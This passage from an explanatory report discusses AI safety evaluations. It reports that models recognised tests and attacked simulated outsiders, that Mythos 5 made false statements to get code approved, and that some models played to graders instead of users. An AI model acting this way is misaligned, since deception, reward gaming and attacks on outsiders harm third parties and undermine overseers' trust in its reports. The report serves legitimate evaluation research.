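GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of the new challenges that the responses to its actions were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore left it out of the incident replays, and its 32% attack rate is hard to interpret. They still count its attacks as violations, because the task did not permit attacks on outsiders even in a simulation. Mythos 5 rarely stated that the responses were fabricated, and its reasoning raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs. But when the researchers asked about the purpose of the task, 45% of its answers mentioned alignment,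 so it was able to recognise a test more often than it did unprompted. The later Claude models raised the possibility unprompted much more often.

UK AISI met the same problem in another study, where the results were good. Neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but AISI could not rule out that awareness of being tested had affected them. This makes good results harder to trust than bad ones. A model that attacks someone it says is simulated may sincerely believe that, but Mythos 5 said the same about a real developer. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in tests as important evidence even when the model says that nothing is real.

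Højmark and colleagues found that some models chose what users wanted because they thought the test's graders would reward it, which made them look loyal to users when they were trying to satisfy the graders. Instilling beliefs through training makes this less likely than stating them in the prompt, and the researchers suggest using the same method to study other tendencies that are hard to measure when models can tell they are being tested. In principle, one could train two copies of Mythos 5 to hold opposite beliefs about whether outsiders in such challenges are real, then see whether they behave differently.

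### Conclusions that depend on intention

Many of the practical conclusions can be drawn without deciding what a model intends. AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default in its cyber tests, and to justify that change it only needed to know that some agents will act against outsiders when they can. An operator who learns that Mythos 5 ignored information about harm but usually obeyed a direct order knows to state prohibitions explicitly and not to rely on them alone. Vaid's experiments with planted cheats also support practical advice that doesn't depend on the model's intentions.

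Predicting what a model will do in an unfamiliar situation requires a claim about what steers its behaviour. If late versions of o3 choose what they expect a grader to reward, they may behave badly where no grader is present, even if they have behaved well in every graded test. A list of past behaviour would not support that prediction, but a result showing which expected consequences change the model's behaviour gives it some support. A claim about steering doesn't depend on the model having conscious intentions.

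Deception is a mixed case. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic called Mythos 5's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". If this means that the model produced false statements because they would help get its code approved, researchers could test it by replaying the conversation with a reviewer who approves code only from contributors who admit their mistakes. A model steering towards approval should then become more truthful. To show that Mythos 5 *lied* in the ordinary sense, researchers would also have to show that it believed the statements were false, and its answers to a separate question are only indirect evidence of what it believed while it was working.

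Timaite and Castelle's warning about shifting blame also applies when a company calls its product dishonest. Anthropic trained the model, and AISI connected it to the internet with the safeguards off. People can ask both organisations to explain those decisions without first deciding whether Mythos 5 intended anything.
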